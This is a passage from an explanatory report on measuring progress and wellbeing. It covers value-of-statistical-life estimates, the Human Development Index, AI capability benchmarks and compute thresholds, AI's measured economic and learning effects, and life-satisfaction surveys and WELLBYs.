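The early VSL data come from Costa and Kahn's *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (2003). They matched census records of wages to deaths in each industry, then compared men of similar age, education and background. If such men earn $4 an hour more in an industry with one more death per million hours worked, employers pay an extra $4 million in wages for each additional death, so the VSL is $4 million. By this method, the VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. The 2024 figure of $13.7 million, in 2024 dollars, comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

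In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones get the following results, in percent a year. Rounding explains the small discrepancies.

| Period | Growth of VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
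| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Over the whole period, lifetime utility grows by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, which makes it about seven times as high after 84 years. Another version in the slides, in which the VSL rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold increase. The abstract of the Trammell and Jones working paper, published later in 2026, puts the rise at "more than a factor of five". A conventional calculation, based on real consumption and a fixed utility function, gives only about a doubling.

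The estimates imply that American lives improved seven times as fast in the 1960s as in the 1950s, a difference few historians would expect. In Costa and Kahn's preferred results, the VSL estimate for 1960 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that estimate is too low, it would make the improvement look too small in the 1950s and too large in the 1960s.

The figure of −0.5 percent a year since 1980 would mean that lifetime utility has fallen by about a fifth. But it comes from comparing a 1980 estimate that covers only men in full-time work with a 2024 government figure for the whole population. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier post on the method, Trammell worried that little could be learned by extending the series in this way. That is a good reason to distrust both the apparent decline and the sevenfold rise, which depends on the same comparison.

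The choice of interest rate matters even more. The baseline adds 1 percentage point to the rate on short-term US government debt (Treasury bills), because investors accept a low return on debt that is so safe and easy to sell. Each extra point divides the result by about 2.3 over 84 years, so if the right rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, the fivefold gain becomes a loss of more than half. A higher rate lowers the estimate because people who pass up a good return on their savings must expect extra dollars to be worth much less to them later. A larger share of the rise in the VSL then comes from extra dollars being worth less to people, rather than from life getting better.

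No single rate is obviously right. A household with credit card debt can earn 20 percent by paying it off, while another keeps cash in a bank account that pays almost nothing. Risky assets such as shares have returned far more than Treasury bills. Trammell and Jones are still working out how to allow for risk, which can also make utility growth negative.

The evidence for 1940 to 1980 is stronger, provided that the VSL estimates are right. Trammell tested the result by assuming that young Americans could have earned a safe 7 percent a year throughout, far more than Treasury bills paid, and that they did not discount the future at all. Utility still rose 61 percent, compared with 46 percent in a generous calculation from real consumption. But in Costa and Kahn's data, the VSL rises about 1.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income per person, while most reviews of other studies put the figure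 nearer 0.5 percent.

Even a correct VSL could rise for reasons other than better lives. The formula measures how much better people consider life than death, so the VSL would also rise if people stopped believing in heaven. Workers may also have learned how dangerous mining was and demanded higher pay for the same risk. Trammell thinks several such explanations may each account for part of the gap, along with real gains from new products. The data therefore support the idea that conventional measures understate past progress, but don't show by what factor.

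### Whether the VSL could guide policy during rapid change

Faster, Please! quotes Trammell and Jones as suggesting that benefits of AI that GDP misses may appear as increases in the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation has raised its official VSL from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, but it uses a formula based on prices and real incomes, so the official VSL would not capture benefits that those figures miss.

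A government that wanted to use the method would have to pay for new wage studies every few years. Costa and Kahn stopped at 1980 because they had no comparable data on deaths by industry after that. Existing estimates also vary widely, and Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* that taking their median creates a false impression of consensus. Automation could make estimation harder, because if robots take over mining and construction, economists will have fewer dangerous jobs from which to infer how much extra pay people will accept for risk.

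The formula could also give false alarms. If a rush to build data centres pushed interest rates up by 3 percentage points while the latest VSL study was five years old, measured utility growth would immediately drop by 3 points, even if nobody's life had changed. Tracking the VSL alone would not help, because it can fall when life improves. For example, new products can make an extra dollar so useful that people spend less on safety. The method is therefore better suited to assessing a decade's progress afterwards than to guiding quarterly policy.

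Governments already use the VSL more narrowly, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Whether to do so is also a political choice. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

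Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. In *Pricing Lives*, Viscusi adjusts an American value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for income and gets $7.9 million for Australia. The same method gives a far lower figure for a very poor country. In the formula, a poor person's low VSL doesn't necessarily mean a worse life, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has few. But the method measures only how fast the value of an extra dollar changes with income, not how high that value is, so it can't correct comparisons between rich and poor people.

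People who are not yet born have no wages or savings from which to infer what they value, so policies that mainly affect them have little effect on measured utility. Living people can misjudge the risks they face. Workers can compare accident records and ask for more pay in a dangerous mine, but no employer pays extra for a danger that everyone faces, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. If most people underestimated that danger, they would value their future as though it were safer than it is, and measured utility could keep rising until the catastrophe happened.

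## Capability indices for people and for AI systems

A capability index scores what people or AI systems can do, so it doesn't depend on what anyone is willing to pay. But without spending shares to use as weights, its designers have to choose the weights themselves.

### Turning several measurements into one score

To build a composite index, designers choose the components, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Each choice can change the ranking, even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose AI system A scores 80 percent on a coding test and 40 percent on a science test, while system B scores 60 percent on both.

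| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 60 | 60 |
| Average in which coding counts for 60 percent | 64 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the two scores multiplied together) | 57 | 60 |
| Simple average after stretching the 35–65 range in science to 0–100 | 48 | 72 |

B ranks first on the geometric mean because it penalises uneven results. Stretching the science scores would make sense if almost every system scored between 35 and 65, because a few points would then separate strong systems from weak ones. No method is right for every purpose. For example, a company that wants a coding assistant may not care about science.

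Similar scores can also describe very different situations. In December 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced an index of how far nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded in each country. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, the least and most developed countries have almost the same average score, at 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and their economies do less damage, while richer countries protect more habitat and have more open public space in their cities. A government could not tell from a score of 0.6 alone what to improve.

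### Sen's argument for measuring what people can do and be

The economist Amartya Sen asked in a 1979 lecture what a society should try to equalise, and argued that neither income nor satisfaction was a good answer. A wheelchair user may need far more money than other people to get around the same city, so people with equal incomes can have unequal lives. Satisfaction can mislead because people who have always been poor may have learned to expect little.

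Sen proposed looking at what people can actually do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. He called the range of lives open to a person their capability. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has more capability because they could choose to eat.

Capabilities are hard to measure because researchers can see what people do but not what else they could have done. Sen also declined to fix a list of capabilities and their weights, because he thought each society should debate these for itself. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who created the Human Development Index (HDI) for UNDP in 1990, wanted a single number simple enough to compete with GDP. Sen helped him, although he thought one number was crude. The HDI uses average achievements in health, schooling and income as proxies for capabilities.

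### The Human Development Index, worked out for India

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each component. A country's score is the distance it has covered between them:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP takes the logarithm of income before scoring it, on the grounds that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities by less than the one before. Doubling income always adds about 0.105 to the income score, whether a country goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. Incomes are adjusted for price differences between countries.

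IANS's *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years of steady gains* (2026) gives the latest figures for India. The following scores use those figures and the minimums and maximums from 2025.

| Component | India in 2025 | Minimum and maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 72.5 years | 20 and 85 | 0.808 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 13.0 years | 0 and 18 | 0.722 |
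| Average schooling of adults | 7.3 years | 0 and 15 | 0.487 |
| National income per person | $10,332 | $100 and $75,000 | 0.701 |

The education score is the simple average of the two schooling scores, 0.604. The HDI is the geometric mean of health, education and income:

HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

Rounding in the inputs can explain the difference from the published value of 0.700. The difference matters only because UNDP classes countries at 0.700 or above as having "high human development". India entered that category for the first time in 2026, by a margin smaller than the rounding error in this calculation.

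The HDI uses national averages, so it doesn't reflect inequality. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers the scores for health, schooling and income according to how unequally each is distributed. If one adult has 2 years of schooling and another has 8, this version uses the geometric mean, 4, instead of the ordinary average, 5, which lowers the schooling score by 20 percent. According to Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026), inequality lowers India's HDI by 30 percent, to about 0.49. Even this version can't show whether the same people are poor, ill and badly educated, because the data on health, schooling and income come from different sources.

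### Where income and human development part

UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) lists the difference between each country's income rank and HDI rank in 2023.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Adult schooling (years) | HDI | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | $46,959 | 70.2 | 8.7 | 0.776 | −54 |
| Brunei | $75,827 | 75.3 | 9.3 | 0.837 | −51 |
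| Qatar | $105,353 | 82.4 | 10.8 | 0.886 | −39 |
| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | 13.9 | 0.938 | −7 |
| Sri Lanka | $12,616 | 77.5 | 10.8 | 0.776 | +22 |
| Cuba | $8,415 | 78.1 | 10.6 | 0.762 | +30 |
| Tonga | $7,438 | 72.9 | 10.9 | 0.769 | +38 |

Guyana and Sri Lanka have the same HDI, though income per person is almost four times as high in Guyana, which started pumping offshore oil only in 2019. A boom like that raises income within a few years, but the average schooling of adults rises slowly because most of them finished school long ago, and better hospitals take time to build and staff. A country that AI made rich as quickly would probably also rise much faster in the income ranking than in the HDI ranking.

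### The implied price of a year of life

In 2010, UNDP switched from an ordinary average of the three scores to their geometric mean. The economist Martin Ravallion then worked out how much income a country could lose for each extra year of life expectancy and keep the same HDI.

Write L for life expectancy and Y for income per person. An extra year of life raises the health score by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of its current value. An extra dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). Since health and income have equal weight, one year of life offsets a loss of about

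Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars of annual income per person. UNDP's figures for 2023 give these results.

| Country | Income that offsets one year of life | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $35 | 5% |
| Benin | $340 | 9% |
| India | $780 | 9% |
| United States | $8,200 | 11% |

Under the limits that UNDP used in 2010, Ravallion found an even wider range, from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. He objected that an index of human development should not place such a low value on longer lives in poor countries.

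The HDI scores capabilities, so these figures should not be read as the worth of a life when the index only describes countries. But if South Sudan's government made the HDI its goal, it would have to prefer an extra $36 of income per person to an extra year of life. Jones and Klenow avoided this in their welfare measure by basing the value of a year of life on what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. No such evidence supports UNDP's equal weights.

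### The ceiling for rich countries

Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing directly to a country's HDI. Nine countries had passed that level in 2023, and the United States was $1,350 short of it. If AI made Americans ten times richer and changed nothing else, their HDI would rise from 0.938 to 0.939. One more year of life expectancy would raise it about six times as much.

The other components have upper limits too. Australian children can expect 20.7 years of schooling, but UNDP counts only 18. It counts life expectancy only up to 85, which Hong Kong and San Marino already exceed, so their HDI would not change if better medicine let people there live to 100.

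UNDP could raise the limits, but that would lower every other country's score. With an income maximum of $750,000, India's HDI for 2025 would be 0.633 instead of 0.699, although nothing in India would have changed. UNDP would also have to recalculate earlier years to keep the series comparable, and might have to do so repeatedly if incomes kept growing as fast as some forecasters expect.

Grafton, Chu and colleagues (2026) find in *Is global human well-being peaking?* that rising income is associated with higher scores on composite indices such as the HDI, but that the link weakens as countries get richer. For the HDI, some of this weakening would happen even if people's lives kept improving, because the index uses the logarithm of income and has a maximum score.

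### What UNDP found in 2025 and 2026

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, which is about AI, argues that development depends "less on what AI can do" than on how people use their imagination and what choices they have. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* reports that progress in human development had slowed to a 35-year low, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021, and that UNDP hoped AI could help restart it.

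The next edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), puts the rise in the world's HDI in 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At this pace, the world will reach "very high human development", a score of 0.800, around 2060 instead of around 2030. UNDP points to conflict, food shortages and an unstable climate, which have left every developing region below its earlier path.

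These figures are weak evidence about AI either way. An AI tutor that helped every child learn twice as much would not change the HDI at first, because the index counts years in school, not how much pupils learn. A chatbot that caught illnesses earlier might take years to visibly affect life expectancy.

### Composite scores for AI systems

Indices of AI capability use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores that runs from 0 to 100. Models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test, so the firm periodically replaces tests. When it did this in January 2026, the best score fell from 73 to about 50, though no model had become worse. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the index version.

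Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index in 2025 to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It estimates a capability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should get 50 percent, one at 160 should get 73 percent and one at 140 should get 27 percent. Two models that share no benchmark can still be comparable if other models link the tests they took. Epoch AI fixed the units by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

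The best score on this index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is good evidence that newer models do better on many tests, but weaker evidence that capability itself accelerated. Stretching the top of the scale and adjusting the curve to match would fit the same results equally well but give a different growth rate. Zero on this scale is also arbitrary, so a model with 150 points does not have 15 percent more capability than one with 130.

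### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to find each system's "time horizon", the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes to do them.

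In METR's first results, published in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR initially put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Long tasks are expensive to add because each one takes days of paid expert work.

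A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. In METR's original data, the tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed 50 percent of the time, which would turn a 10-hour horizon into 2 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most have results a computer can check. Much office work has neither, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can take over a 10-hour working day.

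### Compute thresholds as policy triggers

Test results come too late for a government that wants to impose safety duties before a developer releases a model. Some laws therefore rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

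With 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would reach 10^25 operations in around 29 days. American thresholds have been higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, also uses 10^26.

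Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts and later data rarely change it much. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Korinek and McKelvey assume that better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 5 × 10^23, far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer on each question, without adding to its training compute.

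The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Regulators therefore use the threshold to choose which models to look at first, and a rough proxy works reasonably well for that purpose.

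### Capable machines, modest effects

Economic results have lagged behind AI capability. In early 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected productivity gains of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

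A mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap in profits. While 88 percent of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. Such surveys depend on managers' impressions, and "using AI" can mean anything from a few chatbot accounts to a redesigned company. Real benefits can also fail to show up in profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by a fifth and competition forces them all to lower prices by the same amount, customers gain but profits may stay flat.

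Some of the delay occurs because a job combines many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI makes a third of a lawyer's work ten times faster, it saves only 30 percent of her time. She may then spend part of that checking the output, because she is still liable for mistakes. To save more, the firm would have to reorganise the rest of the work, which usually takes longer than buying the software.

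### The case for tracking AI capability anyway

An AI system has to be able to do a job before it can replace anyone, so capability should rise before productivity or unemployment does. This makes capability useful for forecasting even though it is a poor measure of progress. A labour ministry that sees AI systems starting to complete most bookkeeping tasks could prepare retraining programmes before any bookkeepers lose their jobs.

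Rising capability scores can be an early sign of economic change, but they are only a rough guide to when it will come. Scores have risen for years while most economic figures hardly moved, so a planner who treated every new record as the start of a transformation would have raised many false alarms. The scores are more useful when combined with the price of AI and the share of firms that rely on it for important work. Because developers have reasons to tune their models to popular tests, tests they have not seen in advance are more trustworthy.

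As Kokotajlo argued, some of AI's dangers could arrive before it changes the economy much. An overall index can rise only slightly even when a dangerous capability improves a lot. If one of ten equally weighted tests covers hacking and a model's score on it jumps from 20 to 80, the index rises by only 6 points. Governments worried about hacking or biological weapons need the results of tests for those specific dangers.

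### Whether people can do more when machines do

Sen's argument about income also applies to AI, since people can get very different benefits from the same chatbot. To diagnose a crop disease with a chatbot's help, a farmer needs electricity, a connection and a model that works in her language. About two-thirds of people in rich and poor countries alike expected to use AI for purposes such as education and health, according to *Human Development Report 2025*, a summary of UNDP's findings by the civil-society project CADE. Actual use was much more unequal. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in poorer ones.

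Where people do have access to AI, it can help them learn. In 2025 Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank reported on a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils with places in the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a comparison group on a test of English, AI and digital skills. A gain of that size would move an average pupil above roughly 62 percent of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the additional hours with a teacher may explain part of the gain.

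Help from AI can also leave people less able to manage without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school pupils a chatbot for mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary version solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm.

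Adults can have the same problem when they learn something new. In January 2026 the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for the others, and they were not significantly faster at the work. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

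It is less certain whether experts lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

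Losing an unaided skill doesn't always make people less capable in Sen's sense. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but with a phone they can reach far more places than sailors once could. The loss matters more if the tool might fail or become too expensive, or if people need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. A hospital could track unaided skill by having its doctors examine some patients without AI each month, and a school could do so by holding some exams without AI.

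## Reported wellbeing: life satisfaction and happiness surveys

A capability index can show that people live long, spend years in school and earn good money, but not whether they like their lives. In surveys of reported wellbeing, people rate their lives themselves. Their ratings don't depend on prices or a designer's choice of weights, though they are affected by how people use the scale.

### How answers become a national score

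The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to picture a ladder and say which step they stand on now. The top step, 10, is the best possible life for them, and the bottom step, 0, is the worst. The question is called the Cantril ladder, after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who was using it in American interviews by 1959.

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to rank 147 countries for the World Happiness Report. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people per country each year and weights their answers to match the population. If young men are 10 percent of a country but only 5 percent of its sample, each of their answers counts double. The ranking uses a three-year average, which makes it more precise but slower to reflect a sudden crisis.

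In the latest ranking, Finland comes first with 7.76, the United States is 23rd with 6.82 and Afghanistan is last with 1.45. Scores in the middle are so close together that ranks mean little. Sampling error alone could put the United States anywhere from 12th to 30th.

Gallup also asks whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the previous day, and whether they felt worried, sad or angry. A country's score on each item is the share of people who answer yes. These answers mostly reflect the day's events, while ladder ratings reflect people's circumstances. Helliwell and colleagues find that countries with higher GDP per person have higher ladder ratings, even after allowing for health, social support and other factors. They find no such link between GDP and positive or negative feelings.

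### Comparing policies with WELLBYs

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Ten people who each gain 0.2 points for six months gain one WELLBY between them (10 × 0.2 × 0.5).

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) shows British officials how to use the unit. In one invented example, they must choose between two programmes for patients in deprived areas. Patients in the first gain 0.8 points during eight weeks of support and keep 0.6 afterwards. Patients in the second gain 0.7 points during twelve weeks of group activity and keep 0.5.

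| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Average gain over the first year | 0.63 points | 0.55 points |
| Cost per WELLBY | About £3,200 | £1,000 |
| WELLBYs from a budget of £1 million | About 320 | 1,000 |

The first programme does slightly more for each patient, but the second does three times as much with the same budget.

To compare such gains with other spending, the Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, midway between estimates of £10,000 and £16,000. The lower estimate starts from the government's value of about £70,000 for a year in full health. Healthy people rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is as bad as death. A year in full health is therefore worth 7 WELLBYs, which makes each one worth £10,000. One small survey found that the rating people consider as bad as death is nearer to 2,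 which would raise the lower estimate to about £11,700. The higher estimate comes from the link between income and life satisfaction.

What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* explains that adding up WELLBYs treats every person and every point on the scale as equally valuable. Raising one person from 2 to 3 therefore counts as much as raising another from 8 to 9. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's current manual for judging spending proposals, keeps the WELLBY but warns officials that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money.

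### Easterlin's finding and the replies

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that average satisfaction ratings can stay flat through decades of economic growth, even though richer people and countries tend to be more satisfied than poorer ones at any one time. He concluded that raising everyone's income does not make everyone happier, because people's standards for judging their lives rise just as fast.

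The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson summarises their evidence that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, by similar amounts within countries, between countries and over time. They also found no income level at which the gains clearly stop. Stevenson accepts that the United States does not fit this pattern well, because the share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s while incomes have risen. She suggests that the income gains went mostly to people who were already rich, and that loneliness cancelled some of the benefit. Time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

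A related dispute was over whether day-to-day happiness keeps rising with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (Killingsworth, 2021) collected more than a million reports of how people felt at the moment they were asked, and found that happiness rose just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

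Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the second set of data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness does flatten as income rises, but only among the least happy 20 percent. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group stops rising at an income of about $100,000. Among people in the middle of the range, happiness keeps rising steadily with income, and among the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000 than below. These findings compare people with different incomes, so they don't show how much happier a raise would make any of them.

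Easterlin's puzzle still holds in some countries. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, note that Gallup's ratings have stayed flat in most rich countries and in fast-growing India and Bangladesh, but not in China or Central and Eastern Europe.

### Why a tenfold gain in income adds so little

If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling adds the same number of points. Helliwell and colleagues estimate the relation across countries, holding five other factors fixed, as

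gain in rating = 0.297 × ln(new income / old income)

| Income multiplied by | Gain in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |

A tenfold rise in income would raise the average score in the United States from 6.82 to 7.50, which is between the current scores of Costa Rica and Denmark. The formula also helps explain why Easterlin and his critics could disagree for so long. At 2 percent growth, income takes 35 years to double, and the resulting gain of 0.21 points is hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes over that time.

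Growth could raise life satisfaction more if it also changed the factors that the formula holds fixed. Ten more years of healthy life are associated with another 0.35 points. The same estimates imply that raising the share of people with someone to count on in trouble from 80 to 90 percent would add 0.28 points, which is more than the gain from doubling income. These are correlations, and Helliwell and colleagues warn that causation may run both ways, since happier people also tend to live longer.

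The British Treasury uses a much steeper relation, with a coefficient of 1.96 instead of 0.297. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income would add 4.5 points and push the average British rating, now 6.69, past the top of the scale. The Treasury's figure describes how individuals' satisfaction varies with their own income. Part of an individual's gain may come from becoming richer than other people, which a whole population cannot do at once.

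If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the effect of growth on average satisfaction depends heavily on who receives the money. An extra $20,000 doubles an income of $20,000 but raises an income of $180,000 by only a ninth, so it adds more than six times as many points to the poorer person's rating. If the owners of AI companies took most of the gains from growth, average life satisfaction would barely change.

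### Countries where ratings and GDP diverge

Costa Rica ranks fourth on the ladder with 7.44, well ahead of the much richer United States. Botswana is many times richer than Mozambique, but its people rate their lives at 3.46, compared with 5.34 in Mozambique. Human development doesn't explain such gaps either. Sri Lanka ranks far higher on the Human Development Index than its income would suggest, but it ranks 134th on the ladder, with 4.01.

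Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, ratings rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. Among Western industrial countries, they fell significantly in 15 and rose significantly in only four. In rich countries, ratings fell most among young people.

| Under-25s in | Average rating, 2006–2011 | Change by 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 7.54 | −0.81 |
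| United Kingdom and Ireland | 7.33 | −0.42 |
| Western Europe | 7.31 | −0.31 |
| Latin America | 6.40 | +0.26 |

In the first group, the fall had reached 0.86 points by 2023–2025, although real GDP per person rose in all four countries. By the formula above, a fall that large would normally go with an 18-fold drop in income. The share of these young people who reported sadness the day before also rose, from 15 to 25 percent, so the fall reflects more than harsher judgments of their lives. The decline began well before ChatGPT's release, and researchers still disagree about how much social media contributed to it.

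### Whether the steps are equally far apart

Averaging ratings assumes that the distance from 3 to 4 is the same as from 8 to 9. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if people who answer 8 belong at 10 on a true scale, the second town has the higher average, 6.5 to 6, even though everyone's answer and the ranking of people are unchanged.

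The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that some way of stretching the response scale can reverse almost any finding from happiness surveys. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that replacing GDP with happiness scores "would certainly be premature". Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they don't.

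Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, have since tested this. In experiments, they found that people use rating scales slightly unevenly. They then reran the analyses in 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals to see how far the scale would have to be stretched to reverse each result. About 20 percent of the results could reverse if the unevenness is no greater than people plausibly show, and about 60 percent could if any amount of stretching is allowed. Results with very strong statistical support were much less likely to reverse.

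Stretching the scale cannot reverse a comparison if one group is ahead at every step. For example, if a larger share of Finns than Afghans is above step 1, above step 2 and so on up the ladder, Finland still ranks higher however far apart the steps are.

The sizes of effects are much less reliable than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that the income needed to make up for unemployment can vary tenfold, depending on plausible assumptions about how people use the response scale. Surveys are therefore good evidence that unemployment is bad for people, but poor evidence of how much money would compensate them. This is a serious problem for the WELLBY, because officials use it to weigh wellbeing against money.

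### Whether a 7 means the same in different decades

Even if the ladder's steps are evenly spaced, their meaning may change over time. Someone who answered 7 in 1960 was comparing their life with the best one they could imagine then, without home computers, cheap flights or video calls. If people now imagine a better life at the top of the ladder, the average answer could stay at 7 even though lives had improved a lot.

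Flat ratings have two main explanations. Under adaptation, people get used to what they have and end up no more satisfied than before, so the flat line is accurate. Under rescaling, people do become more satisfied, but they give the same level of satisfaction a lower score than they used to. Prati and Senik note that the two produce the same survey answers, and that no study has yet separated them conclusively.

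Prati and Senik use people's memories to estimate how wellbeing would have changed if people's use of the rating scale shifted over time. Suppose the average rating was 7 in both 1990 and 2000, but people in 2000 remember their lives in 1990 as a 6. On the scale they use in 2000, life has improved by a point. Prati and Senik apply a version of this method that allows for faulty memory to American surveys from 1959 to 2008. With this adjustment, wellbeing rises substantially, roughly in line with GDP, and Easterlin's puzzle disappears.

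The method also gives more believable results in crises. Reported life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but corrected life satisfaction fell significantly. Reported ratings held up surprisingly well in 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown, but corrected ratings fell.

The American result still depends on the assumption made about how people rescale their ratings. Easterlin explained the gap between past ratings and memories differently. He thought that people asked about their past satisfaction recall their circumstances instead, and infer that they were less happy because they were poorer. If he was right, the correction would count economic growth as growth in wellbeing. A statistical office could at least collect the evidence by asking the same people each year to rate both their present life and their life some years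 ago. Without such questions, it would be hard to know whether flat ratings during an AI boom meant that wellbeing had not risen.

### A scale that stops at 10

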